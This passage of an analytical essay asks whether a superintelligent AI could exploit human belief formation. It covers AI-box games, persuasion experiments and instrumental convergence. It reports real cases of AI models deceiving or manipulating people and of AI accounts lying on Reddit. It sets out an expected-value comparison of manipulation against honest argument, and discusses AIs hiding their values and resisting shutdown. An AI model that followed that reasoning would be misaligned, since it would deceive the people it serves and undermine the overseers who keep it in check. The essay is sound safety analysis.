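After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper real money or trick him into letting the AI out by accident. Other rules make the AI player's task easier than a real AI's might be. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and can't consult his friends. If he asks for a cure for cancer and then tests it, the AI player decides whether it works. The gatekeeper can also release the AI on his own, whereas a laboratory could require several people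 to agree. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them.

A gatekeeper with only $10 at stake might also open the box because he finds the idea interesting or wants to draw attention to a danger he takes seriously. Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he began to lose. People may resist better when they have more to lose, but five games are too few to tell. If the stakes made no difference, his two losses would both fall among the last three games 30 percent of the time by chance.

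Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they suggest that someone can be certain no words would change his decision and be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that a person's failure to think of an argument that would convince him doesn't show that none exists. But the gatekeepers made a single decision in a game, and they knew throughout that Yudkowsky was playing the AI. Joining a religion means accepting many claims and living by them for years, with plenty of time to reconsider.

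### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) gives a counterexample. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was vastly more intelligent than the cat and could predict some of its behaviour. But if the cat didn't want to go in, he couldn't have talked it in, even after a career spent studying cats. An AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to get what it wanted by talking to people.

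Cegłowski also doubts premise 3. He thinks people treat intelligence like the speed of a computer chip and assume that a clever enough mind can imitate any simpler one. A mind very different from ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

Matthew Gray replied on behalf of MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. He points out that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. With enough time, someone could also train the cat with rewards. His best point is that humans, unlike cats, often act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, so words alone can influence us much more than they can an animal.

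That is a good answer to the comparison, but language also gives people defences that cats don't have. A cat can't ask who would benefit if it got into the carrier, or warn other cats about the vet. Hiring someone also accomplishes a task without changing anyone's beliefs, so it is evidence that an AI could act in the world, which is a different claim from premise 4.

Cegłowski gave his talk before modern chatbots existed, and they weaken his case for doubting premise 3. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain, complain and argue, and we have nothing like that from cats. A future system might work differently, but it would presumably have access to the same text.

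Cegłowski's other example is the Australian soldiers who used machine guns against emus in the 1930s and failed to get rid of them. Gray answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. This is true of killing rats, but killing them doesn't require persuading them. People also learn from repeated encounters with a persuader, as when they stop answering calls from unknown numbers.

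### Learning what works

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a different objection, which Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a general power that can grow into omniscience. Alexander replies that his own argument requires only that AI models keep becoming more intelligent and at some point exceed human intelligence.

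Alexander's reply supports the idea that a superintelligence is possible, but Pinker's point about knowledge still matters for persuasion. A brilliant doctor can't know that a patient is allergic to penicillin without meeting him or seeing his records. Similarly, a superintelligence might know a great deal about people in general and still not know what would persuade a particular person.

A superintelligent AI would certainly have plenty of general experience. Gray estimates that an old doctor has seen about 100,000 patients, and that Britain's National Health Service sees as many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. For persuasion, the professional canvassers in the debating experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users would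 hold that many in under ten seconds, even if each user had only one conversation a week.

But medical records usually show whether a patient got better, whereas a chatbot rarely finds out what a user believed a year after a conversation. Most conversations also aren't attempts to persuade anyone. To learn what creates lasting converts, a system would have to follow people for months or years. It could try many methods at once, but if each round of tests took a year, ten rounds would take ten years, however fast it could think.

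### Which causes of belief could an AI use?

People's beliefs depend on information, their friends, the sacrifices they see others make, their community and their upbringing. A persuader who understands these influences still has to be able to create some of them.

Information is the easiest thing for an AI to supply, and the experiments suggest that chatbots already do this better than people. A more capable system might also control a person's other sources. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that influences a person's allies and social media as well as the person. Suppose a woman thinks a rumour is 10 percent likely to be true. Three sources confirm it, and she believes that each would confirm a true rumour 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. If the sources are independent, she should now think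 the rumour is 88 percent likely to be true. If all three got it from the same AI, they count as one source, and she should think it only 31 percent likely. She could do the calculation correctly and still be misled, because she doesn't know that her sources all got the story from the same place.

AI can imitate friendship, at least for a while. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* describes an experiment based on a type of fraud in which criminals befriend people for weeks before suggesting a bad investment. For a week, 22 people exchanged texts with two strangers, one of them a chatbot pretending to be human. When the chatbot asked them to download an app, 46 percent agreed, compared with 18 percent for the human. That is about ten people against four, so the result is far from conclusive, and downloading an app is a much smaller step than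 giving up one's savings or religion. But the chatbot did well just by being attentive and remembering what people told it, which a human swindler can't do for a million people at once.

Sacrifice is harder for an AI, because it can't fast or risk its life. It could offer to be deleted for its beliefs, but that would impress only people who thought there was no other copy. It could also invent stories and videos of martyrs, which might work until someone looked for the martyrs' families. The most convincing sacrifices would come from sincere human followers, but the AI would need to persuade the first of them without such sacrifices.

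An AI could provide some of what a community offers. It could fill an online forum with hundreds of friendly artificial members who all agreed with each other, but they couldn't look after someone's children or come to a wedding. It could also introduce its human followers to each other, as a dating site does, and let them form a real community. Their friendships would help keep them in the movement, but they could also quarrel, or learn by talking to each other that the AI had told each of them something different.

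An AI tutor might spend more time with a child than any teacher does, but parents and schools would have to allow it and could stop it. Even if they allowed it, raising a generation of believers would take fifteen years or more. Parents who feared other people's AI systems might keep their children away from those systems, which would protect the children from strangers but give more influence to whichever AI the parents chose.

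An AI that depends on human followers therefore loses much of its advantage in speed. In Stark's model, early Christianity grew by 40 percent every decade. A movement that grew by 40 percent every year would still need 31 years to go from 1,000 believers to 34 million. That would be very fast for a religion, but slow enough for other people to notice and respond.

### Laboratory results and the outside world

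If AI systems already persuade people better than professionals do, we might expect to see the effects around us. In late 2026 researchers disagreed about why such effects were hard to find. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), think their experiments have settled that AI can out-persuade humans, and that the remaining questions are how, where and for whom it will do so. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.

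In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes more modestly that AI is probably more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. He accepts that AI beats professionals in experiments but gives more weight to his impression that it has had little effect in the real world.

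Part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Linch includes building relationships, capturing people's attention and inventing new ideologies or religions. A chatbot, like a champion debater, could win every ten-minute debate and still be bad at most of these. Premise 4 relies on something closer to Linch's meaning, since religions don't usually spread by debate.

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people to listen, and those with settled views are harder still to persuade. If a chatbot changes the minds of 10 percent of the people who talk to it, but only one in 200 of those it contacts agrees to talk, it persuades one in 2,000 of the people it contacts.

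Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with a million dollars could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That could decide a close election, but it is a much smaller advantage than we might expect, given that AI can write an argument for almost nothing.

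UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises a similar doubt. The most persuasive conversations in its research were long and full of information, and it is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside an experiment.

Attention is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already use. If voters ask it whom to vote for, the company that runs it doesn't have to buy their attention. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American campaigns are trying to influence chatbots' answers to voters. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't seem to have information about his election. He got the election website Ballotpedia to list it, with profiles of him and his opponents.

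David Rand, who has tested chatbots on American voters, told Marketplace that a conversation of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. But advertisements usually have small effects, so the conversation's effect may not be large either. His team ran the experiment months before the 2024 election, and the effects of persuasion early in a campaign often disappear by election day.

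In most experiments, nobody argues the other side, either. A voter hears from both parties and from her friends, so some of the effects will cancel out, as they did in the conspiracy experiments when a second conversation corrected the first. An AI that could keep people from hearing the other side would be much more dangerous than one that only argued well.

Outside the laboratory, researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated written arguments, the same model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, and people on that forum have asked to be persuaded. The accounts also lied, for example by claiming to be a rape victim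 or a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic, because anyone who used AI persuasion to seize power would probably lie too.

Persuasion by chatbots may also be common without anyone noticing. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that these conversations are private, whereas anyone can see a billboard and complain about it. If chatbots moved 1 percent of voters from one party to another, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect the change, because the poll's margin of error is about 3 points.

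Some effects should be easier to see, though, because charities and sales companies know how much money they take in. If AI fundraisers could triple donations outside the laboratory, charities would have a strong reason to use them, and the gains would show in their accounts. The donation experiment appeared only in June 2026, so charities have had little time to try this. If the gains are still missing after a few years, that will be much better evidence for Linch's and Simon's caution.

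### Thousands of attempts

A persuader who nearly always fails can still win converts by approaching enough people. Suppose an AI tries to convert 5,000 strangers, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of working. That chance is about a fortieth of the long-term success rate of the workshops Barker studied. On average, the AI would gain five converts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one convert is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent.

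But the AI also fails about 4,995 times. If people report one failure in 100, they will make about 50 reports, or ten for every convert. If the AI makes its attempts one after another, it has only about a 9 percent chance of gaining a convert before someone reports it.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the same system is making all of them. If people are suspicious of a certain kind of message, thousands of copies may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the method works on one person in 100, and a 90 percent chance that it works on nobody. The average is still five converts, but the chance of getting any falls to 10 percent. A single report could also end all the attempts, since a company that receives one can shut down every copy of the AI.

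| Assumption | Average converts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent attempts | 5 | 99.3% |
| Method has a 10% chance of working at all | 5 | 10% |
| Attempts stop after the first report | 0.1 | 9% |
| Attempts stop after the tenth report | 1 | 61% |

Dependence can also help the persuader. If every two converts, including new ones, bring in one more on average, the original five eventually become ten. If each convert brings in more than one other on average, the movement keeps growing until it runs out of willing people.

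How much a few converts matter depends on who they are. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* warns that on the most serious criminal topics, even a low success rate could do great harm. A few trained scientists made Aum's sarin, but very few people chosen at random could make nerve gas. Making many attempts would help an AI most when almost anyone would serve its purpose, because an AI that needed someone in a particular position would have fewer people to try. If only 200 people had access to a certain laboratory, the chance of converting at least one of them at the same success rate would be 18 percent.

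### Would equally capable defenders cancel the advantage?

People could also use AI to protect themselves. In *AI #156 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi discusses a lawyer who used to receive workplace complaints about the length of an email. Some now run to 30 pages, probably because employees write them with AI. Zvi suggests having another AI reduce the 30 pages to a paragraph and answer questions about the rest. If chatbots are persuasive because they pile up claims, an assistant that picked out the few important ones and checked them might remove much of that advantage.

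A filter could help too. If it stopped 99 percent of the 5,000 attempts, the average would fall from five converts to 0.05. The persuader could restore the average by making 500,000 attempts, which might cost very little. But the filter would then block 495,000 messages, and whoever ran it would almost certainly notice the campaign.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that defenders probably have an advantage when a claim is false and someone can check it. The advantage is smaller when nobody can check the claim, as with claims about what happens after death, or when someone selects true facts to give a false impression. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which each political side uses AI to find or invent facts, then tries to control the institutions that produce them. A defender who relied on those institutions would be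 misled along with everyone else.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the truth may not reliably win, because people have often failed to change their minds when those they trusted were wrong. It notes that two AIs arguing against each other may be unable to catch each other's lies. An honest AI may know that a quotation is fake, but not that a supposed friend has spent a year preparing someone to believe it.

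Defence may also fail because people don't want it. Someone who finds comfort in a chatbot may resent another program that warns them the chatbot is manipulating them, as many recruits to new religions resented their parents' warnings. A person who asks an assistant to check everything she reads has to trust the assistant, so whoever controls it can mislead her more easily than a stranger could. Using several assistants from different companies would reduce this risk, unless the companies had trained them on the same data and all made the same mistakes.

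## Would a superintelligence have a reason to exploit these weaknesses?

A system that could make people believe anything might still have no reason to do so. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, although it was surely able to write arguments for them.

Premise 5 requires the AI to have a reason to exploit people. That reason could come from the AI's own aims or from a person or movement it serves.

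### Human cooperation as a means

An AI with aims of its own would probably need people's help to achieve them. One that wanted to calculate digits of pi and one that wanted to cover Scotland in trees would both need electricity and computer chips, and both would need to stay switched on. People would control all of this at first, so both AIs would benefit from human cooperation, and persuasion is one way to get it. This is an application of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

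An AI may not need to change people's religion or politics to get their cooperation. An electricity company, for example, supplies anyone who pays the bills. A creed would be more useful to an AI that wanted many people to make sacrifices for it over many years, or to keep helping it when they had good reason to stop. But creeds spread slowly, and an AI that wanted quick results might do better to persuade one official.

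Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one such theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is shutdown. If we don't know which it prefers and treat each as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a four in five chance that it will avoid shutdown. An agent that prefers another state would have a reason to persuade its operators not to switch it off.

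Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, it contains the favourite state of about 96 percent of agents (100 of 104), so by the same reasoning nearly all of them would go there. A sensible agent would presumably see that 100 ways of counting sheep are much alike. But then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states, because the count depends on how we divide them up.

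### Having a use for something and going after it

Thorstad's main objection is that people often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. A bank's money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob the bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might see that manipulating people would help it and still be unwilling to do it.

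Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that something useful may not be worth the time or effort it takes to get. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to gather resources first.

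Gallow also found that a perfectly rational agent with random desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are and give it more options later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or protect its own survival. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, though, so these results are mainly a reason to doubt arguments meant to apply to nearly any goal.

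In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He accepts that we often can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a million dollars may be worth more to one AI than a million followers, and less to another. But nearly total power would serve almost any goal, so the thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of getting it. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 4, because an AI has a stronger reason to try to control what people believe if it is more likely to succeed.

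Researchers can partly test whether an AI would have scruples like Thorstad's. He is fairly optimistic about language models, because they understand moral instructions well. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

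But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative techniques even when Akbulut and colleagues had told it not to deceive anyone. In a 2026 UK government test, an AI agent deceived real people without anyone telling it to.

### When an AI no longer needs people

An AI's reason to seek cooperation may also weaken as it becomes more capable. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and an AI as two parties dividing the world's resources. In his model, if the AI's inventions make resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI.

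If the AI doesn't care about humans, it will leave them that fifth only if their help accounts for more than a fifth of its output. An AI that could produce 70 percent as much without them would gain from the deal, but one that could produce 90 percent as much would not. Humans could still get their fifth from an AI that didn't need their help if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output.

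While an AI depended on people, it could persuade them to work for less than their help was worth. Once it was independent, it could persuade them to give up any means of harming it. After that, it would have little reason to care what they believed. Mohseni cites Barnett as arguing that such an AI also has less reason to harm people. If so, an AI's motive to persuade people would be strongest while they could still help or stop it.

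*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might want people to prosper. If it takes a share of what people produce, it gains when they produce more. A patient one might even commit to limiting its share, so that people have a reason to work harder. This would discourage an AI from spreading beliefs that make people ill or idle, but it might not discourage it from spreading a false religion that taught people to work hard and hand over the proceeds.

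### Choosing between manipulation and honest argument

An AI that wanted to persuade someone would still have to choose a method. One way to compare methods is by expected value:

pV − dL

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the AI gains if it succeeds, d is the chance that people expose what it is doing, and L is what it loses if they do. Suppose V is 100 and L is 200. Honest argument carries a small risk too, because people may object to what the AI wants or wrongly suspect a trick.

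| Method | p | d | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Honest argument | 0.4 | 0.02 | 40 − 4 = 36 |
| Manipulation that is harder to detect | 0.6 | 0.05 | 60 − 10 = 50 |

In this example, manipulation works more often than honest argument, but honest argument is the better choice unless manipulation has less than a 12 percent chance of being exposed. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

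Manipulation may not be more likely to succeed than honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues found that telling a model to manipulate people did not help it change more minds about public policy. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, an AI would have no reason to choose manipulation, which people would be more likely to expose.

That changes if the AI wants people to believe something with few good reasons behind it. In the conspiracy experiments, models restricted to accurate arguments were about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories. If honest argument's chance of success fell by that much, from 0.4 to 0.13, it would score only 9, less than even the easily detected manipulation. So an AI whose aims suited people would have less reason to manipulate them, because it could tell them the truth about what it wanted.

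The better strategy also depends on L, the loss from exposure. If people would delete the AI when they caught it, L might be 1,000 instead of 200, and honest argument would score 20 while hidden manipulation scored only 10. But if the AI became too powerful to punish, L would be close to zero, and manipulation would score about 60 against 40 for honest argument. An AI's good behaviour while people can still switch it off is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

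An AI that manipulates many people risks exposure each time. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of being exposed, the chance of at least one exposure in 20 attempts is 64 percent. This risk should do more to deter an AI that expects to need people's trust for decades than one that needs it for a week.

The formula describes only an AI that plans ahead and has no objection to manipulating people. A system that values honesty would reject manipulation before calculating anything, just as Thorstad doesn't work out the odds of escaping with the bank's money. A chatbot that has learned from people's approval to flatter them can exploit these weaknesses without comparing methods.

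### Spreading values openly

Katja Grace, in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, thinks an AI with strange values might do better to promote them straight away. Writers on AI risk often imagine that it would hide them until it was strong enough to take over the world. Human values change all the time, at least on the surface, and people influence them by writing and making videos. An AI that wanted to see red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag with that pattern and say it stood for something popular.

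If a share of the world brings roughly the same share of the future, a guaranteed 1 percent is worth ten times as much on average as a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all of it. Grace concludes that we might see less scheming from AIs than many people expect, and that we might see powerful attempts to change human values long before any AI could take over.

Grace's argument is more convincing for harmless values than for dangerous ones. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot if it dislikes what the chatbot promotes, whereas a human blogger with odd opinions can usually go on holding and publishing them. An AI with values that people would hate therefore has more reason to hide them. Some of the methods Grace describes are also less open than writing an essay. For example, an AI that talks to billions of people could quietly take its values for granted, or imply that important people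 share them. Users might not notice, and would have no argument to assess.

### Serving a person or a movement

An AI with no aims of its own could still exploit people on someone else's behalf. The motive in this version of premise 5 clearly exists, since religious and political movements already want converts and companies want customers. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) notes that businesses spent about $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and that a small part of this could fund major research on persuasion.

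Barnes distinguishes this danger from that of an AI seeking power for itself, which would use manipulation as just one tool among several. She is mainly concerned with competition between ideologies. An ideology spreads partly by urging its members to recruit others and by keeping them from leaving. At present, its spread is limited because many people leave anyway and because it also matters whether its claims are true. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits.

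Small changes in how many people a movement keeps can make a large difference over time. If 80 percent of each generation pass on a belief to their children, about a third of the original families will still hold it after five generations. If AI tutors and companions raised that rate to 98 percent, about 90 percent would still hold it.

Barnes expects parents to respond by keeping their children away from AI that other people control, which would isolate each group further. The worst outcomes she imagines are groups that can no longer cooperate, or authoritarian governments that nobody can dislodge. But she thinks that people have exaggerated the influence of social media, and that humans must have evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers. She guessed that the danger was about a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems with the wrong goals, and that about a quarter of the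 catastrophes caused by such systems would involve persuasion across a whole society.

In *Persuasion Tools*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) likewise expects ideologies to become better at spreading and harder to give up. He predicts fewer and more powerful ideologies, because large movements would have more money and data to improve their persuasion tools, and central control would help them prevent splits. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. He labels the post speculation and expects the change to be gradual because defences will improve too.

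One of his precedents, the printing press, suggests a different outcome. He mentions the idea that it helped cause Europe's religious wars, but it also helped Protestants break away from Rome and then from each other. Rebels could afford their own presses. Persuasive AI may strengthen a few large movements if only governments and big companies can run the best systems, but it may multiply small ones if anyone can run them.

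### Will models persuade people of anything on request?

A movement that wants to use an AI for persuasion needs one that will do as it asks. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation FAR.AI, measured how readily models comply. The researchers told models to argue for 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of kidnapping and terrorism. Another model played a user who began with little or no belief in the statement, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Simulating the user avoided exposing people to terrorist propaganda, but it means the test can't show whether the messages would have worked.

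Models that refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade people in about 30 percent of the most serious cases, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. GPT-4o almost never refused after the researchers trained it on harmful examples.

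Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table gives their results for clearly harmful topics.

| Model | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with little reasoning before it answers | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with more reasoning | About 25% |

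The companies have since released newer models, but these results show that developers can nearly eliminate this behaviour, and that it can return in a more capable model. The instructions told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, and said that this was research. Without those two lines, Gemini 3 Pro still tried about 75 percent of the time.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were much more willing to promote conspiracy theories or to persuade users to weaken human control, for example by giving an AI full access to a computer system. They refused only 15 to 20 percent of these requests. Kowal and colleagues note that their test measures whether a model obeys an open request. An AI that was building a user's trust for its own purposes might behave perfectly in such a test, since refusing to recruit terrorists would help it seem trustworthy.

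### What the companies and the law forbid

Developers try to reduce this behaviour through training, and some have written rules about manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, allows the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. These rules forbid almost exactly what premise 5 predicts, but they protect people only as far as training makes the model follow them.

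Companies also set risk thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise extra precautions. In 2023 OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion. The highest was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to premise 4. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion this way, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning.

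Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google then reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people, but that there was no evidence it did so more effectively. Yet in Google's tests, the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and the tests had too few participants to tell whether this was due to chance. A company that tests too few people may therefore fail to notice when its model crosses a threshold.

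Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. It forbids systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply to systems that aim to distort behaviour and to systems that do so unintentionally.

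However, Akbulut and colleagues point out that the bans apply only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An AI that tricked a lonely man into giving his savings to a sect would probably break the law, but it might not if it used the same tricks to bring him into a church where he was happy.

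## Does the argument also count against superintelligence and those who fear it?

If intelligence doesn't keep people from holding false beliefs, it may not protect a superintelligence from them either. It also may not protect the clever people who worry about superintelligence, and some critics think this worry is the kind of belief the argument describes.

### Reasoning errors in language models

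Today's language models make some of the errors that psychologists have found in people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models tested for eight cognitive biases. The models behaved as the biases predict in about 18 to 57 percent of situations. One cause is that models learn from text by people who made these errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that training on human ratings can make the errors worse, because the raters are biased too.

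But the models' errors differ from ours in some ways. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management problems, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. An irrelevant number pulled every model's answers towards it, as it does with people, by about a sixth of the answer scale on average. Describing a choice in terms of losses instead of gains also changed the models' answers, but in the opposite direction from people's.

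Models that reasoned at length before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. But Kraishan tested each bias with only five problems and could not vary the length of reasoning in every model.

The bias that matters most for religion and politics is the tendency to favour one's own side, and language models may not share it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes repeating four studies of political reasoning with models instead of people. The models did not seem to reason as the human participants had. Kahan argued that people misread evidence mainly to keep their friends. If he is right, we would expect this result, because a model has no friendships to protect.

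A superintelligence could also reason well and still be wrong. The follower who trusted his leader reasoned correctly from bad information. An AI trained on a biased selection of text could do the same on any question where it couldn't check the facts itself.

### Talking a model out of a correct answer

Many models will also give up a correct answer if someone objects to it. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions. When a model answered correctly, they challenged it eight times without giving any evidence, using messages such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this."

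Eight of the nine models resisted challenges better than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned about 6 percent of its correct answers at some point. Claude 4.5 answered the most questions correctly at first but abandoned 52 percent of those answers at some point, though it often returned to them later. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming to be an expert worked badly on most of them.

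More capable models are usually harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models resisted persuasion better. Some older models are exceptions. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An scored six models on how well they resisted four rounds of misleading arguments. The larger version of Qwen 2.5 scored 33 out of 100, and a version a tenth of its size scored 49. Training on examples of such arguments raised GPT-4o-mini's score to nearly 99, but left two Llama models below 14.

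Firmness at the start isn't a reliable guide either. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four models, and the one that gave in least often to the first challenge got worse most often when the challenger continued.

Models are sometimes right to change their answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is how we want anyone to respond to criticism. Some of the changes may also be sycophancy, since a model can express agreement without changing its underlying assessment.

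We can infer little about a superintelligence from these results, because it might no longer have such weaknesses. They matter more for the assistants that people might use to check a persuader's claims, because an assistant that gives up a correct answer when someone insists it is wrong would be poor protection against a persistent liar.

### Wrong about the world, right about people

An AI with false beliefs could still be a dangerous persuader, because persuasion, unlike fighting a war, mainly requires being right about people. Dorothy Martin convinced a doctor that a flood and a spacecraft were coming, though neither came. At least some founders of the world's large religions must also have been mistaken, and they still attracted enormous numbers of followers.

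Sincerity may even help a founder spread his message, because he doesn't have to keep track of lies and will make the sacrifices that convince others he means it. An AI that believed something false could likewise spread it without lying. Rules against deception wouldn't stop it, and researchers who tested it for dishonesty would find none.

A false belief could also give the AI the motive premise 5 requires. If it wrongly concluded that people would suffer terribly unless they adopted a certain creed, it would have a compassionate reason to convert them. If it used only arguments it thought were sound, it would be spreading an error but not exploiting anyone.

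Persuaders lose some credibility for being wrong when people can check their claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested language models that argued for true or false answers to science questions. The models were very persuasive, and the study found no advantage for those arguing for the truth. But when people could find out which answers had been correct, a model's past record affected how much they believed it, though they adjusted their trust imperfectly. A mistaken AI would therefore lose credibility faster on claims people can check, such as weather forecasts, than on claims they can't, such as descriptions of life after death.

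Mistakes about people would harm the AI more, because they would directly undermine premise 3. The odd reactions that Kraishan measured are not mistakes about people, since a model can learn from psychology textbooks how people respond to the wording of a choice, even if it responds differently itself.

### The robed visitors

In his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", Cegłowski grants that many believers in superintelligence are extremely clever and can out-argue almost anyone. But he wonders whether something about very clever minds makes them vulnerable to a religious conversion about AI.

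He imagines that some people in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years to carry humanity away. You question them for an hour, they answer everything, and you are completely convinced. You have taken the inside view by judging the arguments on their merits. Taking the outside view means considering who is making the arguments and what they resemble. These people live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so he argues that you should conclude they are a cult, even though you can't refute them.

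Cegłowski says that belief in superintelligence, seen from outside, is a religion for people who don't believe in God. It has an all-powerful being that will be either kind or diabolical, and it offers several routes to immortality. Its believers think that the end is near and that they need money to prepare for it.

The science writer John Horgan makes a similar comparison in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He says he is always astonished by smart people who believe things he finds preposterous. His examples are Francis Collins, a geneticist who was then director of the US National Institutes of Health and who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky, for his beliefs about machines. This is premise 1 again, with Yudkowsky as one of the people it describes. But the comparison shows only that Horgan disagrees with two able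 men, not which of the three is mistaken.

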